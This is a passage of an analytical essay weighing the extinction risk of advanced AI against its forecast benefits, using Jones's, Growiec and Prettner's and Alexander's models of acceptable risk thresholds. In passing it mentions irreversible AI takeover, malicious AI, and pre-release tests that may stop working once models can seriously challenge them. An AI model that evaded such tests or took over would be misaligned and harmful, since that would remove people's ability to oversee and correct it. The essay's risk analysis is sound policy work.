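If each release carries a 2% risk of extinction, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving one release and an 82% chance of surviving ten. The chance of survival falls to 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, when extinction becomes more likely than survival. Halving the risk to 1% only postpones that point to the 69th release. Häggström warns against applying a 2% limit to each release because the risk accumulates in this way. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

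The companies might reply that the releases are not independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their safety methods are sound and every release is harmless, and a 10% chance that the methods are flawed and each release has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The first release then carries the same 2% risk as before, but the total risk over 35 releases is only about 10%, because no release is dangerous unless the methods are flawed. Each safe release is also evidence that the methods are sound, just as each harmless pull of the trigger is evidence that the revolver is empty. After ten safe releases, the probability that the methods are flawed would fall to about 1.2%, and the risk from the next release to about 0.24%.

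This reassurance depends on the releases being alike, but companies try to make each new model more capable than the last. Häggström argues that the tests developers run before release seem to have worked so far mainly because the models were not advanced enough to seriously challenge them. Surviving thirty systems that couldn't have killed everyone is little evidence that we would survive the first one that could. The risk may also grow as capability rises. If it started at 0.1% and doubled with each release, the total risk would reach 43% after nine releases and 72% after ten.

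The risk could also fall after a success. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* distinguishes the danger of going through a transition from the danger of remaining in a vulnerable state, and suggests that a superintelligent system could defend people against other threats, including malicious AI. If the first such system worked and protected everyone from later ones, the gamble would resemble a single operation. Even partial protection could greatly reduce the total risk. If the risk started at 2% and halved after every release, the total would stay below 4%, however many releases followed.

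That reply applies only to a success large enough to provide the protection. A chatbot that turns out to be harmless doesn't protect anyone from its successor. The most dangerous period would therefore be one in which developers kept releasing systems strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak, or too poorly controlled, to prevent one. A company that wants to treat its next release as a one-time gamble has to explain why that release would be the last gamble.

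### Betting everything

The essayist Scott Alexander has used a rule from gambling to argue that even a very good bet may not be worth staking civilization on. He was answering Aaronson's complaint that opponents of nuclear power did great harm by blocking a useful technology. Alexander agreed about nuclear power but thought that a technology that could destroy the world needed different treatment.

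He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on one coin toss a day and guesses correctly 75% of the time. A correct guess doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it. Each bet returns an average profit of 50%, so staking everything every day gives the highest average wealth, about $7,600 after five days. But the gambler has a 76% chance of having nothing by then. The average is high because of the 24% chance of five correct guesses, which would leave the gambler with $32,000. After fifty days, the gambler would have about a one in 1.8 million chance of being extremely rich, and would otherwise have nothing.

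The Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If q is the probability of winning and b the profit on each dollar staked, the gambler should bet the fraction

q − (1 − q)/b

of his money. With q = 0.75 and b = 1, that is one half. A gambler who follows the rule can expect his money to grow by about 14% a day over a long series, whereas one who stakes everything loses it all at the first wrong guess and can't recover. The formula also shows why the rule never permits staking everything when a loss is possible. However large the prize, the fraction can't exceed q, so someone with a 2% chance of losing should never bet more than 98%.

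Alexander thinks of science and technology as an excellent series of bets. Some fail badly, as leaded gasoline and thalidomide did, but society recovers and the successes outweigh the failures. Ten gambles on technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, would probably leave some people dead from accidents and everyone else better off. Ten gambles at the same odds on technologies that kill everyone when they fail would leave humanity a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. He doesn't rule out all such gambles, because every technology has some minute chance of ending the world and he would be sorry if nobody ever built AI.

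The Kelly rule probably does not support his caution about a single gamble. The rule works because a gambler who will bet again needs money to do it, and that reason does not apply to someone who bets only once. The rule would still apply to a single bet if the value of money rose with its logarithm, so that each doubling was worth the same amount. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so losing everything would be infinitely bad, and a person should then refuse any chance of extinction, however small, which almost nobody would do. It would also be wrong to apply the rule on top of the threshold calculation, because V0 and V1 already reflect how people feel about gambles, and their dislike of risk would count twice.

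The casino also differs from the world in that the gambler can keep his $1,000 by walking away, whereas humanity faces some risk whatever it does. The gambler can also choose to stake only half his money, but a machine that would kill everyone if it failed puts all of humanity at risk. Developers can sometimes reduce the stake by building specialized systems, or by testing weaker ones first and stopping if they misbehave. Reducing the stake is the most useful practical lesson of the Kelly rule, but it helps only as long as people can survive the failures.

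Alexander's argument is much stronger if the gamble repeats. Suppose each AI release has an independent 2% risk of extinction, and each success makes the world 3% better. The threshold rule requires an improvement of only 2.04%, so someone who applied it to each release in turn would accept all of them. After 35 releases, humanity would have a 49% chance of having survived. If it had, the world would be 2.8 times as good as at the start, so the expected value would be about 1.4 times the original. After 350 releases, the expected value would be 26 times the original, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be less than one in a thousand.

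These gains can continue only if life can keep getting better without limit. If the best possible world were worth three times the present one, at most another 7% of improvement would remain after 35 releases, and within a few more releases the next success could not add the required 2.04%. The threshold rule would then forbid further gambles, but humanity would already have run a more than 50% risk of extinction.

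## How large the benefits are said to be

Applying the threshold rule requires an estimate of how much better life would be if the AI worked. People who praise AI's benefits have not always tried to provide one. In 2015 Sam Altman told a technology conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". SIEPR, which quotes the remark, adds that he did not appear to be joking. Others have since given figures for cures and economic growth, but usually without weighing them against the risk.

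Dario Amodei forecast the benefits in an essay about what powerful AI could do "if everything goes right". He, Altman and Musk gave their estimates of the danger, about 10% to 25%, in interviews, as *The Economics of p(doom)* notes. Economists such as Jones have done more to weigh the benefits against the danger. Jones compares growth of 10% a year, which would multiply incomes more than fifty-fold in forty years, with a stated risk of extinction.

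### Cures and longer lives

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness, and people could live to 150. He says the list isn't based on any rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in the details.

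Amodei's case for such speed is that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, arguably drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a large supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very skeptical that a century's progress could happen in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments depend on earlier results.

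The CRISPR example shows that one discovery came late. It is less helpful for estimating how many others are within reach, because in hindsight we can identify only the discoveries that someone eventually made.

The forecast for lifespan is less certain than the one for disease. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". But the first doubling added about 35 years, and he acknowledges that it did so mostly by keeping children alive. The second would have to add about 75 years by slowing aging. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but the same proportional gain would raise a life expectancy of 75 only to between 94 and 113. Amodei thinks people who reached 150 might benefit from further advances and live as long as they wanted, though he doesn't promise that biology allows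 it. Bostrom assumes lives of about 1,400 years in his simplest calculation.

### Economic growth

Forecasts of growth differ even more. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues review the published estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 0.7% over ten years. He thinks most of the tasks that AI can currently affect are either of little value or too hard for it to do reliably yet. Aghion and Bunel made different assumptions about adoption and which tasks are worth automating, and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

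At the other extreme, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested in 2021 that there was a 30% chance that, before 2100, growth would exceed 30% a year for at least a decade. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, cites this figure and calls it tentative. Ten years of 30% growth would make an economy nearly 14 times as large.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain how that could happen. At present, a country that gets richer can't quickly produce more workers, but if AI could do most jobs, it could buy more computers, run more AI workers on them and become richer still. Some of those workers would do research that made the others more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and find none decisive. They conclude that growth about ten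 times as fast as today's is plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

The main counterargument concerns what economists call weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of many tasks, all of them essential:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is one half, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Ten tasks with an output of 1 each then give a total of 0.1. If machines did one task without limit and the other workers stayed where they were, the total would rise to only 0.111, a gain of 11%. Automating five tasks would double the original total and automating nine would multiply it by ten, but output would become unlimited only if all ten were automated. Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks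 would increase the gains, but most of them would still come when the last few tasks were automated.

| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Whatever they think likely | 2.5% by 2050 |
| The same economists | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% by 2050 |
| AI experts in the same survey | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 5.3% by 2050 |
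| Jones and Tonetti, first case | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, second case | The whole economy develops like the computer industry | 13% by 2040, without limit around 2060 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier than in either case | At least 30% by 2040 |

The 13% in the table comes from Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which gives it as the fastest growth by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. The blogger considers it far too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement mainly to weak links. According to Coey, Jones and Tonetti's paper forecasts that output will be just 4% higher by 2040, whereas AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They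 asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

Other models produce explosive growth much sooner. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive within six years when machines take over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Such results depend on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, since researchers can work side by side only on problems they can divide among themselves. The article still considers a technological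 explosion probable once machines automate research.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve. The benefit is therefore hard to estimate, even for people who agree about the technology. The economists were also less certain about a world with very capable AI, for which their combined forecasts gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% a year by 2050.

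Because of weak links, humanity might also face a substantial risk years before it received much of the benefit. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), weak links delay the large gains until machines can do almost everything, but a single broken link can do great damage. An AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made people fifty times richer.

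### What the extra risk buys

A person deciding whether to build superintelligence should count only the benefits that people couldn't get more safely. In the running example, the world without AI is worth 100 and success is worth 125, so the threshold is 20%. Suppose that narrower AI, with a negligible risk of extinction, could raise the value of the world to 115. The additional benefit of superintelligence is then

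125 − 115 = 10,

not 25, and the threshold falls to 1 − 115/125, or 8%. If narrower AI could bring the world to 120, the threshold would be only 4%. The benefits of narrower AI belong in the baseline, because people can have them without taking the larger gamble.

Acemoglu's estimate therefore belongs in the baseline too. He calculated what fairly modest AI would do in the near future, so critics of superintelligence can't cite his 0.7% as the benefit of taking the risk. Enthusiasts also can't count better office software or today's medical tools as reasons to build something much more dangerous.

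Nobody knows how much of the medical benefit narrower AI could deliver. AlphaFold, which Amodei calls a narrow tool, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but he, like Barnett, expects most of the acceleration in medical progress to come from more general AI that would do everything biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments. However, the AI Amodei describes is only roughly as clever as the best human scientists, though much faster and more numerous. If that AI could double lifespans, only benefits beyond that would count as reasons to build a far more intelligent machine.

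For economic growth, weak links support the opposite conclusion. If most of the gain comes only once machines can do the last few tasks, an AI that can't do them would miss most of it. That strengthens the case for accepting extra risk, but only if automating those tasks requires a more dangerous AI and not just better robots, more power stations or easier planning rules.

Estimates of the benefits also have to exclude progress that would happen anyway. Karger and colleagues extrapolate their economists' forecasts to an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, and $43.7 trillion under the economists' general expectations, a difference of $11 trillion, or 25%. About two-thirds of the growth between now and 2050 in the rapid scenario would also occur under the general expectations. Those expectations already include some AI, so the difference measures the effect of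 faster AI progress than the economists expect, not the total effect of AI.

In medicine, the benefit that remains after subtracting what would happen without AI is mostly that progress comes sooner. According to Amodei, cancer deaths have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and by 87% in a hundred. The 95% fall he forecasts is somewhat better than the trend, but he describes the whole forecast as a "compressed 21st century", meaning progress that human scientists would eventually have made. Making that progress sooner would save people who would otherwise die before it arrived, which is an enormous benefit on the existing-people view but a much smaller one on the impersonal view.

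### Surviving without gaining much

The threshold rule in its simplest form assumes that the AI either kills everyone or delivers everything its makers hope for. It could also leave people alive and not much better off. If s is the probability that survivors receive the full benefit, and the others are no better off than in the baseline, the threshold becomes

p* = 1 − V0 / (V0 + s × (V1 − V0)).

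With V0 = 100 and V1 = 125, the threshold is 20% if survivors are certain to benefit. It drops to 11% if they have an even chance of benefiting, and to less than 5% if the chance is one in five. If half of the surviving futures were worth 125 and the other half 75, the average would be 100, and no extinction risk would be worth taking.

Humanity could survive transformative AI and still end up worse off than it is now. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes cases where people live on but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state, and it treats an AI takeover as irreversible. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy and peace the way he expects it to improve health, because it is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. Even an AI that cures cancer and obeys its owners perfectly could therefore leave many people less free than they are now.

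The gains may also go to a minority. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically but reduce workers' share of income, so wages could rise or fall. If output rose tenfold while that share fell from 60% to 5%, total wages would fall by a sixth. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that rapid AI progress would raise the share of American wealth held by the richest tenth of households from 71% in 2023 to 80% by 2050.

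Extinction, by contrast, would affect everyone equally. If ten people's lives are each worth 100, and an AI would raise one of them to 350 and do nothing for the rest, the average would rise to 125. That again gives a threshold of 20%, but nine of the ten have no reason to accept any risk. Taxes or shared ownership could spread the gain, so forecasting the benefit partly requires forecasting political decisions.

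Amodei puts average income at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He hopes poorer countries' economies will grow 20% a year, but calls this a dream scenario, not the default outcome. Jones points out that an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Total world output would therefore understate the value of that growth. It would also miss most of the value of better health, since a cheap cure for cancer could save millions of lives while reducing medical spending and adding little to measured output.

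New treatments also need trials and delivery. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But a vaccine trial can show results within months, whereas a trial of a drug against aging may take decades unless researchers find reliable early signs that the drug works. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

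If the cures arrive ten years after the AI is built, building it a year later still delays them by a year, so a lag of this kind doesn't by itself reduce the harm of postponing the AI. The lag matters more to the old and the sick, because many of them would die before the new treatments reached them even if the AI were launched early.

### Gains so far

The clearest effect of AI on economic statistics so far is the money companies have spent on it. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025. A data center adds to GDP while it is being built, even if the AI it later runs turns out to be useless. The figure therefore reflects how much investors expect from AI, but provides very little evidence about whether they are right.

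Evidence that AI makes the economy more productive is weaker. Karger and colleagues cite research that found productivity gains within individual firms, but they say the effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Evidence on jobs is mixed. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was only weakly related to whether firms had adopted AI.

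The small gains so far are consistent with the forecasts of explosive growth. Economists in the survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and the weak-links model also predicts modest gains until machines can do nearly everything. For the same reason, a few years of strong growth from today's AI would not show that incomes are about to rise fifty-fold.

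AlphaFold's success at a problem scientists had worked on for decades is good evidence that AI can speed up a step in medical research. Amodei's forecast depends on every later step speeding up as well, including animal experiments, trials and manufacturing. More direct evidence for the forecast would be several AI-designed drugs passing their trials unusually quickly, followed by cancer deaths falling much faster than 2% a year.

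## Trading extinction risk for economic growth

How much extinction risk a rise in income would justify depends on how the value of being richer compares with the value of being alive. Jones compares the two using two small models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). Some of the inputs can't be measured precisely, so he uses the models to find out which inputs matter most and doesn't claim an exact answer.

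### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones takes $10 million as typical for an American aged 40 who might live another 40 years, which makes each year worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. A year can be worth more than a person spends in it because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, matter far more than the last few thousand.

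The other main input is γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and let u be the value of living for a year at that level, on a scale where today's average is worth 6. Jones's formulas then become

u = 6 + log c when γ = 1,

u = 7 − 1/c when γ = 2,

u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ = 3.

When γ is 1, a case economists call log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

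Suppose AI would double everyone's income forever, and incomes would otherwise stay where they are. The value of a year would rise from 6 to 6.69, 6.5 or 6.375, depending on γ, and the threshold rule would allow a risk of 10.4%, 7.7% or 5.9%. Larger gains give these thresholds:

| Permanent rise in income | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
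| 55-fold | 40.0% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

When γ is 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, and a year of the average American's life is already worth 6. Unlimited wealth can therefore add only a sixth to the value of life, which justifies a risk of up to one in seven. Log utility has no upper limit, so any chance of survival, however small, would justify gambling for unlimited wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1.

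According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, most estimates of individual risk aversion are also above 1. But economists infer γ from ordinary decisions about risk and saving, so applying it to a fifty-fold rise in income is a long extrapolation.

The ceiling itself may rise too. The economist Philip Trammell, cited in Tom Houlden's summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, points out that someone with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than someone with unlimited wealth could a thousand years ago, because there are more medicines, foods and devices to buy. If AI inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the threshold for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 would rise from 14% to 25%.

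### Choosing when to stop

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run an AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, about five times the average American rate over the past 150 years, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur at the start and that consumption stays constant afterward.

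Suppose δ is 1%. Running the AI for one more year would raise consumption by 10% for good, which is worth a tenth of a year's consumption in every later year. It would also bring a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss is 0.06. The gain is larger, and people should run the AI. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12 and they should never switch it on. The general rule is to stop when

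value of a year of life = growth rate / δ.

With 10% annual growth and a 1% annual extinction risk (δ), people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. A year of life is worth six years' consumption at the start, and more as people get richer, because extra consumption means less to them. How long it takes to rise from six to ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

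| γ | Time running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the best policy is to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for an enormous rise in living standards. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, people should stop once living standards have risen by 57%.

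The 33% is lower than p*, the highest risk that someone with log utility would accept in a single gamble for the same 55-fold rise, which is 40% (see the earlier table). It is lower because people who can stop at any time should do so once the next year of growth isn't worth that year's risk, even if the whole program would still be better than nothing.

The result changes quickly with δ. If δ is above 1.67%, people who value a year of life at six times their annual consumption should refuse 10% growth at all three values of γ. Even with log utility, the total risk worth running falls from 33% when δ is 1% to under 10% when δ is 1.5%, because at 1.5% it is best to stop within seven years. Jones calls his values of δ "completely made up", so it would be a mistake to quote the 33% figure as his advice.

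Poorer people should accept more risk, because they gain more from each extra dollar. If γ is 2, someone living on half the average American consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. They should accept an annual extinction risk (δ) of 2%, which the average American refuses. They should run the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%.

### A single gamble

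In Jones's second model, which uses the threshold rule, humanity either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year after allowing for births. The thresholds would be the same if he counted only people alive now and each of them discounted their own future by 1% a year.

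For γ = 2, total welfare per person alive today is

7/r − 1/(r + g),

where g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate plus the mortality hazard, here 2%. The first term, 350, is the value of having unlimited wealth from the start. The second is what people lose by having less. It is 25 if consumption grows by 2% a year and 8.3 if it grows by 10%. Adopting the AI therefore raises welfare from 325 to 341.7, and

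p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Jones's thresholds for the other cases are:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited wealth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises the threshold only from 4.9% to 7.1%. This new threshold is half the 14.3% in the earlier example, where incomes would never have grown without AI. Here, people would approach the ceiling anyway, and unlimited wealth only gets them there sooner. At γ = 3, ordinary growth removes two-thirds of the benefit and leaves a threshold of 2.6%.

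If the estimates of 10% to 25% from Amodei, Altman and Musk referred to extinction, even unlimited wealth without the cures would not justify the gamble for anyone who accepted those estimates and had a γ of 2 or more.

### Adding lower mortality

When Jones assumes that the AI also halves the mortality rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the threshold for 10% growth rises to 29% at γ = 2 and 26.5% at γ = 3. He explains that cures are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change people's chances of being alive. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does for someone who is already rich.

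With r at 2%, a life counts as 50 years after discounting. Halving the mortality hazard lowers r to 1.5% and raises this to about 67 years. By the threshold rule, that one-third increase justifies a 25% risk even without any gain in income. With γ = 2 and growth still at 2%, the threshold for halving mortality is 25.8%, so faster growth contributes only about three percentage points of the 29%.

The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits. If narrower AI could halve mortality with a negligible extinction risk, the only reason to build the more dangerous AI would be faster growth, and the threshold would fall from 29% to 4.3%. Jones assumes that mortality falls as soon as people adopt the AI. A twenty-year delay would lower the threshold less, to about 23%.

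Jones also gives the distant future more weight by lowering the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%. The rate can be negative because births add to the number of people whose welfare counts. If the AI brings unlimited wealth but no cures, the threshold at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. The threshold would approach zero if r did, because ordinary growth would eventually bring later generations close to the same ceiling, and they would lose everything in an extinction. If the AI also halves mortality, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%.

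The 91% comes largely from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. In the formula, r falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future count eleven times as much, and 1 − 1/11 is 91%. The figure assumes that a larger population is better in proportion to its size, and anyone who doubts this has reason to reject it.

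Jones anticipates part of the objection with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles and then stops growing, and without discounting, the threshold for acceptable extinction risk is 50%. That is still a huge risk, but the threshold applies only if people must build the AI now or never. If they can wait, later generations could get the longer lives from a safer AI.

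### Growth without AI and the option to wait

In the first of Jones's models, consumption stops growing when people switch the AI off. Houlden adds 2% growth in the years without AI and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With γ at 1.01, 10% growth and a δ of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to about 14%. In another of his cases, switching the AI on is no longer worthwhile. The effect is smaller when the AI makes people rich very quickly, because another 2% a year is worth little to them.

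Houlden also considers a six-month pause that makes the AI safer, lowering δ from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. If the AI would bring 30% growth, the pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause lowers δ to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, people lose more from waiting for the growth than they gain from the added safety.

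He then lets people choose how long to pause. If δ falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%. His original results suggested that such pauses made sense only with a low γ or a low discount rate. But in August 2025 he reported an error in the code and said a corrected version had found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. The original results are therefore poor evidence against waiting.

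In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and no cures, postponing a safe AI by ten years lowers total welfare by only about 1.6%. An immediate risk of 4% would be acceptable if the only alternative were never to build the AI, but waiting ten years would be better if it brought the risk below 2.9%. If the AI would also halve mortality, delay would lower welfare more, and waiting ten years would be better only if it cut a 10% risk to about 5% or less.

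### A threshold of one in 100,000

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use similar formulas but find a far lower threshold. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and discount the future by 3% a year. With γ = 2, which they consider realistic, they would build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below one in 100,000. With log utility, the threshold is about 45%.

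Growiec and Prettner's result differs from Jones's because they value life differently. Jones starts with the observation that a year of life is worth about six years' consumption, and adjusts the formula for each γ to fit it. Growiec and Prettner start with subsistence, the least a person can consume and stay alive. They give life at that level a value of zero and let γ determine the value of life at higher levels. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At γ = 2, this makes another dollar almost worthless, and a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American.

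Replacing their value of life with Jones's, while keeping their growth and discount rates, gives very different thresholds.

| γ | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner | Their threshold | Threshold if a year is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years' consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | About 430 years' consumption | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | About 47,000 years' consumption | 0.001% | 7.8% |

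It is hard to believe that people consume 47,000 times what they need to survive, because an American who consumes $40,000 a year could then stay alive on 85 cents a year. If people consumed 100 times the subsistence level, which is still a high estimate, the threshold at γ = 2 would be about 0.5%. That is much stricter than Jones's result but about 500 times as high as one in 100,000. The one-in-100,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk people with ordinary preferences would accept.

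With γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a negative value to life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, it implies that people on the average income in sub-Saharan Africa, about $2,000, would be better off dead, which is plainly false. Log utility (γ = 1) gives life a negative value only below about $100 a year, so it fits poor people's lives much better, but most estimates of γ are above 1.

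A single γ probably does not describe both the step from poverty to comfort and the step from comfort to unlimited wealth. The average American's threshold depends on the second step, but the first matters more for most of the world's population, so thresholds calculated from American data may be too low for them.

Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction. At γ = 2, certain extinction is acceptable in their calculation if it comes at least 379 years after an AI takes over. With a discount rate of 3%, everything after 379 years has only about one hundred-thousandth of the total weight. Someone who cares about distant generations will find this result far too lenient, even though the same calculation gives a very strict limit on immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner advise caution because γ describes how people spread their spending over time and may not describe their willingness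 to risk extinction, which they call "uncharted territory".

### Paying to reduce the risk

People who accept a risk may still want to spend heavily on reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build the AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

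Jones's baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would eliminate a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,400 a year for each American. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

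The 1% risk in this case is well below the 4.9% that the earlier model allows for growth alone at the same γ. A company therefore can't conclude from a risk below p* that it has done enough about safety.

The least certain part of the calculation is how far spending on safety research would lower the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. If safety work could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best share of GDP to spend on it would fall to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

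Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with log utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in their example grows by 30% a year, so someone who gave up that much would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

### A tenth of humanity or a tenth of a chance

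In all his calculations, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad. He concedes that the thresholds for acceptable risk could be lower for the many people who think extinction is worse.

Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary explanation for that view. Someone who dies in an ordinary accident may leave children, but nobody leaves descendants if the whole species dies. Natural selection should therefore have made people more averse to a danger they all share than to separate dangers of the same size. This may explain the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is right. A better justification is the wish for something to outlast one's own death.

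How far this lowers the threshold depends on how much worse extinction is than the individual deaths it involves. If extinction is twice as bad as those deaths and γ = 2, the threshold for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If the AI would also halve mortality, the threshold falls from 29% to 17%.

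## Trading extinction risk for longer lives

Jones's second model allows a large extinction risk mainly because AI might halve the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom bases the whole calculation on longer lives and counts only the people alive today. When he compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, a risk of up to 97% is worth taking. He then asks how long people should wait if waiting makes the launch safer, and in that case the acceptable risk can fall to a few percent.

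### Forty years against 1,400

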